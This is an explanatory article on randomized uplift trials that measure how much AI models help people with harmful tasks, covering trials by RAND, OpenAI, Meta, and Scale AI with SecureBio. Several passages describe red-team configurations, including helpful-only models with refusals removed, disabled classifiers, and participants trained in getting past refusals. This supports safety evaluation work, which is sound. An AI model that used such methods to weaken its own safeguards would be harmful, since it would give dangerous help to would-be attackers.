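# What the AI group is given, and how well it uses it, in trials of AI misuse uplift

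## What an uplift trial measures

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. The model is nearly always a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. In trials about misuse, the task stands in for part of a harmful project, such as planning an attack or carrying out a laboratory procedure, and researchers often replace anything dangerous with a harmless substitute. The participants who get a model are the AI group, and those who get only ordinary resources, usually the internet, are the control group. *Uplift* is the difference in task performance between the two groups.

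Although "uplift" suggests a gain, that difference can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the name a misnomer for this reason. They interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, in fields from education to cybersecurity. Biology was the most common subject, and seven of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse.

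Developers used to rely on benchmarks, which are cheaper than uplift trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which researchers score a model's answers. As long as models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, a developer could cite the scores as evidence of low risk. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A researcher who helped set up a large laboratory trial that year, giving a personal view on the website of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that benchmarks alone were no longer enough. A high score doesn't show that a novice, meaning someone with little or no training in the field, could turn the model's knowledge into a working result.

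Developers' own thresholds are also about people. The one that Anthropic applied to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026 is whether the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A trial includes such people and a benchmark doesn't, so a trial's result is, as the METR post describes it, the combined effect of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. It is difficult to separate the two, and to tell what the combined result implies about an attacker who is more skilled and more determined than the volunteers.

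### Random assignment and the two groups

If participants could choose whether to use the model, those who chose it might well be more capable or motivated than the rest, and nobody could separate the effect of those traits from the effect of the model. Random assignment prevents this by balancing the groups, on average, in prior knowledge, patience, manual skill and even traits that nobody measured. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would produce, access to the model is the likely cause.

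An uplift trial estimates the effect of having access to the model, which is not quite the same as the effect of using it, because some members of the AI group will barely open it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such studies, advises researchers to keep these people in the main analysis as members of the group they were randomly assigned to, an approach called "intention-to-treat". Excluding them would undo the randomization, because people who persist with a tool differ from people who give up on it.

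The measured uplift depends just as directly on what the control group gets. Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues heard about limited the control group to basic internet search, while others provided human experts or other software. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety and capabilities), Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were far weaker. This keeps the baseline fixed as models improve. But McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that such a baseline is hard to reproduce with real participants, because search engines now build AI into their results and AI text has spread across the web.

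Participants in the control group can also cheat by using a chatbot at home. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where a patient in the control group probably can't get the drug. If cheating improves the control group's work, it narrows the gap between the groups and the trial understates uplift. Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they have an AI model, so some of the difference between the groups may come from what participants expect of the model and how hard they try as a result. Researchers can at least hide from graders which group each participant was in.

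### The five parts of a configuration

"Access to AI" could mean ten minutes with a free chatbot or two months with a specialised research system. The *configuration* is everything the AI group gets: the model, its safeguards, the tools around it, training in its use, and time.

The model is the exact version, or set of versions, that participants can use. McCaslin and colleagues note that giving participants several models may raise performance, because they can ask one to check another's work, but a trial run that way is little use for judging one developer's product. The version can also change during a study. One interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues, who was preparing a cybersecurity experiment, saw a public model refuse requests more often after an update. A three-month trial that spans such an update measures the combined effect of both versions.

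Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop a model from giving harmful help. A *safeguarded model* is the model as the public gets it, with all of these working. The model may refuse outright or give a harmless answer of no practical use, or the system may pass the question to a weaker model. Claude Fable 5 passed some biology queries to a weaker model, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut such switches by about 85% in the company's testing. A trial of Fable 5 before that update and one after it could have given participants quite different amounts of help under the same product name.

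Tools are what the model or the participant can use beyond plain conversation, such as web search, image upload, the ability to run code, and software that lets the model work through many steps by itself. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that in a laboratory trial, a live video feed from the bench to the model might help with troubleshooting. The interface also belongs in this category, because participants use a model less when the chat window the researchers built is slow or awkward.

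In these trials, "training" means teaching participants to use a model, though developers use the same word for how they build one. Some participants don't know that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues consulted thought that a trial meant to show a model's maximum effect needs participants who have either had some training or already know the tools. But a course for the AI group alone might also teach its members some biology, which would inflate the measured difference between the groups. Teaching both groups avoids this problem, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did before randomizing participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

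Time means both the number of hours participants have and the period over which those hours are spread. Participants use some of their time on the task and some on learning how to get useful output from the model, so a one-day trial and an eight-week trial can differ in how much time they allow for each. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same question after six months of learning.

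Published accounts often leave out parts of the configuration. Another interviewee complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a long planning exercise.

### Refusal training and safety classifiers

"Safeguards off" is ambiguous because it can refer to two kinds of safeguard. The first is built into the model through training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further to act as an assistant, and part of that training teaches it to decline harmful requests by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The second is a *safety classifier*, a separate program that monitors the conversation and blocks dangerous content. Switching off the classifier does not change the weights, so the model still refuses harmful requests.

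A *helpful-only model* is one that the developer never trained to refuse, or whose refusal training the developer has removed. A public model with its classifiers disabled still has that training and can still refuse, which affects results. When SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested early versions of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had disabled the biological content filters. The model still refused so often on one set of multi-step tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from them. In open conversation, it tended to give brief, general answers to high-risk questions and withhold practical detail. OpenAI supplied a separate version with reduced refusals to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

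Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has less restrictive safeguards. Even so, refusals also lowered scores in Anthropic's uplift trials, and participants generally worked with an earlier helpful-only version. That version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The versions used in trials therefore range from the full public product, through models with classifiers off and reduced refusals, to helpful-only models, which may still refuse some tasks. Trials near the public end of this range are informative about ordinary customers, while those near the helpful-only end bear on what the model could contribute if its safeguards failed.

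### In what sense user skill is a confound

*AI proficiency*, which several of the sources call AI literacy, is a person's skill at getting correct, usable help from a model and noticing when the model is wrong. People often call it a confound in uplift trials, which is true in one sense but not in another.

Strictly, a confounder is something that affects both who receives a treatment and how well they do. Random assignment prevents proficiency from affecting who receives AI access. Proficient people end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and those in the control group have no AI to use their proficiency on. The measured difference is then a valid estimate of what access did for those participants in that configuration, unless the groups differ by chance. Chance differences matter more when trials are small (the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants).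 *Principles and Guidelines* therefore advises researchers to measure AI literacy beforehand and to randomize separately within bands of similar skill.

Reading an uplift estimate as a property of the model alone is a mistake, because participants' proficiency with the model changes the size of the effect. Statisticians call such a variable an effect modifier. Randomization doesn't remove it, because how well people use a model really does affect how much it helps them. The claim "This model gives 25 points of uplift" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and with what configuration. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for a complete claim, which should name the population and task, the kind of access, the comparison and the period, and should treat anything beyond that scope as needing more evidence.

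One of the interviewees in Paskov and colleagues distinguished between how good people are at using AI for a task now and how well they would perform if a developer launched the model and people then became much better at using AI over the next few years. A trial measures the first, but those who decide on safeguards often want to know the second.

The bias can run in either direction. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company that recruits its own employees may end up with an AI group more technically sophisticated than many plausible attackers. A trial can rarely determine the direction by comparing its more and less skilled participants, because detecting a difference in effect between these subgroups takes about four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect.

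### An invented example

Suppose that on some task the control group succeeds 10% of the time. The *model-alone score*, which is what the model achieves on the same task with no human participant, is 60%. Participants in the AI group draw out the model's answer on some share of attempts. When they do, they succeed as often as the model would, and otherwise they perform like controls. Call the share *d*. Then

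success rate = *d* × 60% + (1 − *d*) × 10%

and the uplift, after subtracting the controls' 10%, is *d* × 50 percentage points.

| AI group | Share of attempts that draw out the model's answer | Success rate | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 50% | 35% | 25 points |
| Highly proficient users | 90% | 55% | 45 points |
| Ordinary users who meet refusals | 30% | 25% | 15 points |

The same model produced all three results, and a well-run trial would find each of them, give or take sampling noise. The first row is the *realized uplift*, the gain that the study's participants achieved. The second is the *available uplift*, the gain that a highly proficient user could have achieved with the same model. The two rows differ by 20 points because the participants fell short at *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The participants in the third row are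 no less skilled than those in the first, but the safeguards reduce their uplift by 10 points.

It is harder to work backwards from the uplift to the model's ability and the users' skill, because different combinations of the two can produce the same figure. A trial that reports 25 points could have tested this model with users who draw out its answer half the time, or a much weaker model, with a model-alone score of 35%, whose answer participants drew out every time. Practice could add 20 points in the first case and nothing in the second, which is a large difference to anyone worried about a patient attacker. Telling the two cases apart requires a second measurement, such as the model-alone score or the results of a group of trained users.

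This arithmetic can overstate uplift because it assumes that a participant who fails to get the model's answer loses nothing, whereas a real participant may follow a wrong answer stated confidently and do worse than the controls. It can also understate uplift, since a person who catches the model's mistakes can do better than the model alone, and the 50-point ceiling would then not hold. The value of *d* depends partly on how the trial is set up. Better tools would raise it, and a longer course or a few more weeks of practice might too, so part of what looks like the participants' skill is due to the researchers' choice of configuration.

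## Three configurations from 2024 at RAND, OpenAI and Meta

Some of the earliest evidence that chatbots might help someone plan a biological attack came from a 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues, which involved about ten undergraduates and four chatbots and found some potential for uplift. The exercise had no control group with only internet access, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out, so a search engine might have helped the students just as much.

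RAND, a US research institute, made that comparison in a trial it published in January 2024. OpenAI followed six days later and Meta in July. RAND's participants used models with their safeguards in place. OpenAI gave half of its AI group a version of GPT-4 that rarely refused, and taught all its participants how to prompt. Meta connected its Llama 3 models to web search, a store of scientific papers and software for calculation. These models are far weaker than today's, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but later trials have reused each of the three configurations.

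### RAND's models and their refusals

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to play attackers and write a plan. Every team had the internet, and some also had one of two unidentified chatbots from summer 2023, labelled LLM A and LLM B. Both chatbots had their safeguards in place. Teams with a chatbot used it through a chat window built for the study and received a two-page introduction to using an AI assistant, with advice on prompting and dealing with refusals.

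Experts then rated how workable each plan was on a 9-point scale. Teams with LLM A averaged 0.12 points more than teams with only the internet, and teams with LLM B averaged 0.56 points less. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the models made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large 87% and 25% of the time, respectively (p = 0.87 and 0.25). The researchers estimated that, with only four teams in each of the three conditions, the trial could reliably detect a change of about one point. It could easily have missed a smaller effect in either direction.

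The chat logs and debriefs show that LLM A refused many detailed questions and that its users went back to searching the web. One team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". Another said the model "doesn't want to answer a lot of things". Most of the LLM A teams had similar complaints, mainly about biology but also about some operational planning.

LLM B answered more readily, but it slowed its users in other ways. One team found that getting an answer could take four or five attempts. The model also produced useful material in small pieces, and users felt they had to check its answers. A team that was pleased with LLM B and reported getting the information it needed later received the lowest score of the 12 teams in the main comparison.

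Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models available at the time. Their configuration can't really support this conclusion for LLM A, because a model that declines to answer produces the same score whether or not it knows the answer. The conclusion is better supported for LLM B, which did answer and still didn't help. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested any model without guardrails.

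RAND ran the first published trial to compare safeguarded models with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Scale AI and SecureBio, also used public models, but much newer ones.

### OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4

The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had 100 participants. Fifty were experts with PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use the internet alone.

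In OpenAI's trial, the 25 experts in the AI group had a research-only GPT-4 that answered risky biology questions directly, which made it close to a helpful-only model. The 25 students in that group had the standard GPT-4 that OpenAI was then offering to software developers. For security, OpenAI restricted the research version to vetted experts, who worked at a guarded site, without their phones, while a proctor watched their screens.

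Neither version of GPT-4 could browse the web, run code or analyse files, though participants could browse the web themselves. OpenAI had turned these features off as a precaution and conceded that they might have made the model noticeably more useful. A participant who wanted GPT-4 to assess a paper would have had to find it and paste in the text.

All participants, including the control group, took a training course run by Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. OpenAI wrote the part about language models, which covered habits such as asking the model to work step by step, give evidence for its conclusions and indicate any uncertainty. It also covered common failures, including invented facts, and known ways of dealing with refusals. Participants then had time to try the models and ask staff questions.

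Participants had up to five hours per session. The median expert finished in 3.03 hours and the median student in 3.16, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. The time limit therefore hardly mattered for these tasks, although it is hard to know what participants would have done with GPT-4 over several weeks.

### How large was the gain, and how certain?

Participants answered five research questions, one for each stage of a hypothetical biological threat, from the first idea to release. Graders scored the answers on 10-point scales without knowing which group each came from. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no evidence that the model saved time.

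Part of the gain in completeness may reflect how much participants wrote down. GPT-4 wrote at length, while people searching the web don't always record every detail they find, even when they think it important.

OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences were statistically significant. The lack of significance depends on the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers who run many tests will probably get a few significant results by chance, so the correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. OpenAI tested each measure, for each task, in each cohort. With five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, there could be as many as 50 tests, and a p-value would then have to fall below 0.001 to be significant. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if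 it had tested only that measure, without a correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected to the correction within days. He argued that it makes sense when researchers make many unrelated comparisons with no particular hypothesis, but that this trial existed to answer one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He also noted that groups of 25 are small, and that failing to find a significant effect doesn't prove there isn't one.

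Marcus is right that the trial does not show GPT-4 to be harmless, and OpenAI didn't claim that it did. The company read the results as a sign that the research version may help experts, though it is less clear how strong a sign they are. Marcus drew attention to one of the five tasks, on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the accuracy level that OpenAI had marked as concerning, compared with one of the 25 without it. That is only five people, and if they had been going to reach that level anyway, random assignment would have put at least four of them in the AI group about 17% of the time. It is more persuasive that the experts' results on this measure favored the group with GPT-4 on all five tasks. Marcus proposed repeating the trial with more experts and a single test chosen in advance, which seems the right response.

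### Why the experts gained more than the students

Refusals are an obvious possible explanation, since the experts had the version that rarely refused. OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around refusals. It searched the conversations for typical refusal wording and found some in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'. In a second check, GPT-4 flagged 28 responses in the student group and 17 in the expert group, a much smaller gap. Both counts include some technical errors.

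If refusals had cancelled the benefit of one conversation in ten, they would have reduced a gain of 0.88 to about 0.79, still far above 0.25. This calculation is rough, because the refusals may have fallen on the questions where help was most useful, and a search for standard refusal phrases would miss vague answers and questions that students gave up on asking. Still, it is a reason to doubt that refusals explain the whole difference.

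The cohorts also differed in what they knew. Experts asked more detailed questions and were presumably better able to recognise a good answer. The students may have been more proficient with AI, since around half of them used language models every day and very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of prior use on accuracy, though it had too few people at each level of experience to be confident. The company argued that the research version made up for the experts' lack of practice, because they didn't need to know how to get past a refusal. But that is only one part of AI proficiency, and people using the research version still had to ask good questions and notice invented facts themselves.

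Even the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than refusals. The research version gave longer lists (18 items instead of 10 in one example), included more figures and was more likely to cite web addresses, some of them made up. An expert who did better with it might have benefited from the extra detail rather than from fewer refusals.

For these reasons, the difference between 0.88 and 0.25 does not measure the effect of refusals. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts, partly because its students were older and better educated than it had intended. The trial's lasting contribution was the practice of giving participants a model with reduced refusals, which Anthropic also adopted in trials of models with their safeguards removed.

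### Meta's chemical and biological trial

People can download Meta's Llama 3 models, run them on their own machines and connect them to any software they like. A trial that gave participants only a chat window would not have tested such a setup. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a chemical and biological trial in which pairs of participants had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control group had the internet, and the AI group had the internet plus a Llama 3 model with three additions.

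The first was web search. A language model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and it can be wrong about details that rarely appear in that data. A model with search can send a query, read the pages that come back and base its answer on them. Meta's version could also read PDF files, the format of most scientific papers. Search makes answers more current and gives the user sources to check them against. It may also help a novice who doesn't know which technical terms to search for, because the model can turn an ordinary question into a specialist one.

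Retrieval draws on a fixed collection of documents assembled beforehand. When a user asks a question, the software searches the collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input with the question. Meta used a keyword search to collect hundreds of scientific papers and loaded them in advance. Retrieval can supply a detail that the model didn't retain accurately from training, from a specialist paper the user has never heard of. But it can only find what is in the collection, and a search that picks the wrong passages may mislead the model.

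Code execution lets the model write a short program, run it and read the result. This helps with long calculations, which a language model may get wrong in plain text, because the program does the arithmetic exactly as written. Meta provided Python, a programming language, and Wolfram Alpha, a service that answers mathematical and factual queries. These tools help with quantities, conversions and data. The answer will still be wrong if the calculation is based on a false assumption, and the tools help much less with the many parts of a plan that involve judgement.

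Experts scored the finished plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy, level of detail and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant uplift overall, or when it analyzed the larger and smaller models separately or the chemical and biological scenarios separately. It said it had run a preliminary study to make sure the trial would be large enough, but it published neither the scores nor the number of teams. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether "no significant uplift" means almost no difference or a fairly large one with wide uncertainty. Meta also didn't specify whether the models in this trial could refuse requests, so readers can't tell whether refusals limited how much the models and their tools could help.

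### What the control group could already do

The control group could get most of what these tools offered in some other form. Its members could run their own searches, open the same public papers and find a calculator online. The trial therefore measured the gain from having a model do the searching, reading and calculating, rather than the value of search or calculation itself to someone planning an attack.

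That gain may be small when the information is easy to find. One of RAND's teams said it could open a paper and get 90% of what it needed. OpenAI was surprised that a quick search often turned up detailed material on dangerous biology. In its trial, people with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question, which suggests that they were partly using the model in place of a search engine. OpenAI also had to threaten to disqualify control participants who used the AI features that search engines were beginning to add.

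Time limits also affect the difference between the AI and control groups. A control group can make up for slower searching over several weeks but may not be able to in six hours, so a tool that only saves time can still raise the AI group's score in a short trial. Meta's short sessions should have given its AI group some of this advantage, but the company reported no significant difference.

Someone at Meta had already gathered the store of papers for the AI group, while the control group had to find the literature unaided. If the AI group had done better, some of the credit would have belonged to whoever chose the keywords. Giving both groups the same papers would have left the model as the main difference between them. Meta also supplied all the tools together, so its results can't show whether any one of them was useful.

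A tool could widen the difference between the AI and control groups if it let people do something that the control group couldn't do with a browser. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could take the first steps in operating specialist biology software, which might lower the expertise needed to use it. Control participants might be able to download the same software, but many wouldn't know how to use it. Meta's trial was an early test of a model as part of a larger system. Anthropic has since taken this approach further with agent runs, in which the model uses tools to work through the task in place of a participant.

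### Meta's hacking trial

Meta's other trial gave participants much less equipment. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, 31 of them experts in offensive security (breaking into systems to test them) and 31 novices in that field. The novices were technical people already comfortable with the Linux command line, so they were not typical of the general public.

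Participants tried to take control of practice computers on a hacking-simulation service. They had one hour on the first computer with a search engine, then one hour on a second with a search engine and an "unmoderated" version of Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model. They used the model in a chat window that wasn't connected to the target computer, so they had to copy text between the two. Nobody told them which model it was or how much to use it.

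The researchers divided each attack into four phases, from scanning the network to gaining full control, so the 31 novices could have completed 124 phases in total. They completed 32 without the model and 39 with it, a rise of 22% but only seven phases. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts), and no novice took full control of a machine in either hour.

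A more basic problem is that everyone used the model second. Wan and colleagues randomized which machine came first, so a difference in difficulty between the two should cancel out, but they did not randomize when people had the AI. The novices may have improved in the second hour because of what they learned in the first. They may also have been tired or worried about their next meeting, as some sessions ran late. Learning would exaggerate the model's contribution, while tiredness or worry would hide some of it, and the data don't show which effect was stronger. Giving half the participants the model in the first hour would have largely solved the problem.

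How people used the model also mattered. One participant let it finish every answer because they believed the observers wanted complete output, and felt slowed down by the wait. One answer that the researchers reproduce took 37 seconds to generate, and delays like that add up over an hour. Several experts were unimpressed with the quality of the help. One thought the model was good at weighing possible next steps but poor at identifying a specific way in.

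After the session, 22 of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts felt they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model. These impressions had almost no relationship to measured improvement, with correlations below 0.2. Similarly, the RAND team that liked LLM B scored poorly.

Meta also tested Llama 3 405B as an attacker working without a human, and every attempt it made to exploit a weakness failed. The target was different from the one the volunteers faced, so the test doesn't show how well the model would do on their task alone.

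### Did refusals separate RAND's result from OpenAI's?

RAND's participants met refusals and showed no measurable gain, while OpenAI's experts met hardly any refusals and gained 0.88 points. Refusals may explain the difference, but these results don't establish that RAND would have found uplift with a less restricted model. OpenAI mentioned its research-only version as one possible explanation, along with its larger sample, its scoring and the design of its tasks.

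RAND's and OpenAI's results may not actually disagree. RAND could reliably detect only effects of about one point or more on a 9-point scale, so it could easily have missed a gain the size of OpenAI's. The two scales measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly, but RAND's data don't rule out a modest benefit. OpenAI's gain might also be partly due to chance.

If the results do differ, refusals are only one of many possible explanations. The table shows what each trial covered here gave its AI group.

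| AI group | Safeguards on the model | Tools for the model | Guidance on using AI | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's teams | In place | Custom chat window; no tools reported | Two-page introduction | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours each |
| OpenAI's experts | Refusals largely removed | None | Training session with practice | Five hours |
| OpenAI's students | In place | None | Training session with practice | Five hours |
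| Meta's planning pairs | Not reported | Web search, retrieval, code execution | Not reported | Six hours |
| Meta's hacking volunteers | "Unmoderated" model | None | None on how much to use it | One hour |

The tasks differed at least as much. RAND's teams of three wrote open-ended plans, which had to be both biologically and operationally sound to score well. OpenAI's participants worked alone on set questions that had correct answers. GPT-4 could plausibly be useful for answering such questions and of little use for writing such plans, with or without refusals. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both organisations had tested only information and planning, and that both may have overstated what their results implied about biological attacks.

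OpenAI's experts all had doctorates and laboratory experience, while RAND's teams combined people with backgrounds in strategy, biology and language models. RAND didn't name its models, so readers can't tell how LLM A or LLM B compared with GPT-4 in ability.

RAND's data don't favour the explanation that refusals were the main obstacle. If they had been, the teams with the more willing model should have scored higher than the teams with LLM A. They averaged 0.68 points lower, although with four teams on each side the difference could easily be chance.

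The other hint comes from a team outside the main comparison, whose members were highly experienced with language models and skilled at getting past refusals. This team received the highest score. But Mouton and colleagues read its chat logs, spoke to its members, and attributed the success to careful reading of published research. They found that the model had contributed little. The score is also uncertain, because fewer experts graded the plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

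RAND's participants described losing time to refusals and giving up on the model, and there is no reason to doubt them. But the two trials can't show how much the refusals hindered them. To measure that, researchers would have to give similar people the same task and the same underlying model, and randomly assign who gets a version that refuses.

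## Scale AI and SecureBio's trial with public models

RAND's teams got no measurable help from safeguarded chatbots in 2023. The public models of 2025 were far stronger, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, found that they helped biology novices a great deal. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the AI data and testing company Scale AI, set novices a range of biology tasks on a computer ("in silico"). Some novices had AI models and some had only the internet. The researchers also collected scores from experts and from models working alone on several of the same tests. This is the first trial covered here in which an AI group can be compared directly with the models it used. Meta had also tested its model without a human, but against a different target.

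### Two cohorts and two designs

The 57 participants were in two cohorts. The ten in the first mostly had degrees outside the sciences, in subjects such as English, film and sociology. Over two months, each answered dozens of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having the models and having only the internet. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. Each typically did one long programming or design task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to do it with or without the models.

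Alternation makes each of the ten people their own control, so an unusually clever or patient participant raises both averages. But something a participant learns from a model on one question may help with the next, when the model is gone, which would narrow the gap between conditions. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia author, calls the whole study a randomized controlled trial, but the label strictly applies only to the 47. A bigger limitation is that six of the eight sets of tasks depend on the same ten participants, and even hundreds of answers from ten people are weak evidence of how other people would do.

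The participants were novices in biology, but some in both cohorts had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. The researchers describe some as expert red teamers, people who probe models for weaknesses. Most of those doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. The researchers didn't report a measure of AI proficiency or separate results for the more experienced participants, so it is hard to know whether a typical member of the public would have gained less.

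### Several models at once

The AI group worked through a single tool that connected to o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and other models. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through, when Anthropic released it, and 11% of participants used it. Participants used Gemini 2.5 Pro most, for about a third of all messages. They could also use Gemini Deep Research up to once an hour. This agent searches the web and writes a long report, and participants used it on 37.5% of their tasks.

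The researchers wanted to imitate a malicious user, who can consult several companies' products and compare the answers. This setup is more realistic than a trial of one chatbot, but less useful to any one developer.

The control group searched the web with AI summaries turned off. The tool recorded all use of its models, so its records would have shown whether anyone in the control group used it, but not whether they used a chatbot elsewhere.

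Participants had up to 90 minutes per question in the four lab-focused multiple-choice sets, and four to six hours for most of the longer tasks. The 13-hour limit in the study's abstract applied to a single virology task. Every half hour, participants submitted their best guess and their confidence in it, and they could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last guess.

On most question sets, the AI group's scores rose with each half-hourly guess, while the controls' scores barely moved. A test that records only a model's first answer would miss this improvement. This trial also found much more uplift than earlier ones. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post drafted with AI assistance, suggests that the generous time limits explain the difference, but better models are a simpler explanation. The time limits seem unlikely to be the cause because OpenAI's participants had five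 hours, more than participants in this trial had for most questions, and on the task with the 13-hour limit the AI group did no better than controls.

### What 4.16 means

According to the abstract, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than controls. The figure is actually an odds ratio, which isn't the same thing. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The researchers estimated accuracy at about 5% without models and just over 17% with them:

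odds without models = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

odds with models = 0.17 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.205

The second is about 3.9 times the first, or 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) when calculated from less rounded accuracies. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, an uplift of about 12 percentage points.

When controls score as low as they did here, the odds ratio is fairly close to the ratio of accuracies, but the two diverge quickly on easier tests. If controls had answered half the questions correctly, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant 81% accuracy for the AI group, only 1.6 times the controls' accuracy. The odds ratio is therefore not a fixed multiplier of accuracy that carries over to other tasks.

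A score of 17% is still poor, as *Novice Uplift?* objects, but the questions were very hard and the marking was strict. On three of the sets, each question came with a list of statements, and a participant had to pick out every true one to score at all. The lists had four to ten statements in the format the researchers used to test the models. Someone guessing at random would get a list of four completely right about one time in 16, and a list of ten about one time in 1,000. Experts averaged only 22% on the virology questions.

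The 5% and 17% are also statistical estimates that adjust for differences among participants and questions, and they are lower than the plain averages. Every average the researchers report for the AI group on a particular set is above 17%.

### Scores against experts and against models

The AI group beat the controls on seven of the eight sets. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect. A dash marks a score that the researchers either didn't collect or showed only on a chart.

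| Tasks | Controls | AI group | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 (best model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | – | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |
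| Programming task with the largest gain | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – |
| Long-form virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |

The first three tests cover practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. LAB-Bench tests research skills like reading figures and finding results in the literature. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions written to test the limits of models.

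The programming row is based on about 15 people, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the result a lot. On another of the three programming tasks, nobody in either group scored anything.

Novices with models outscored experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' advantage may come from time. However, the controls also had up to 90 minutes and did far worse than the experts. The comparison leaves out experts with models, who might have done better than anyone.

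On molecular biology, the best model scored 0.492 by itself, and the novices using models scored 0.253. Someone who pasted each question into that model and copied its answer would have roughly doubled the novices' score. The gap on LAB-Bench was smaller but in the same direction. The novices scored lower even though they could consult several models, search the web and take an hour and a half. The models answered these questions in one go, with no worked examples.

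The novices' tie on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is less impressive than it looks, because 0.411 is the average across the models tested. At least one model must have scored at least that, so a participant who knew which model to trust could probably have beaten the group's average just by copying its answers.

Humanity's Last Exam is the one case where people with models clearly beat the models alone, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth conversation is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence for that is thin. There were only 18 questions, and the participants' score of 0.278 corresponds to five right answers. Four would have given 0.222, almost the same as the best model's score. The researchers also cut data collection short because a few participants had found questions from this test posted in full online, so some of the extra points may have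 come from the web rather than from conversation with the models.

### Too little trust, or too much?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI's incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting its correct advice. Either could have held the novices back. Zhang and colleagues think under-reliance is the more likely explanation. They say that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but don't report how strong the relationship was.

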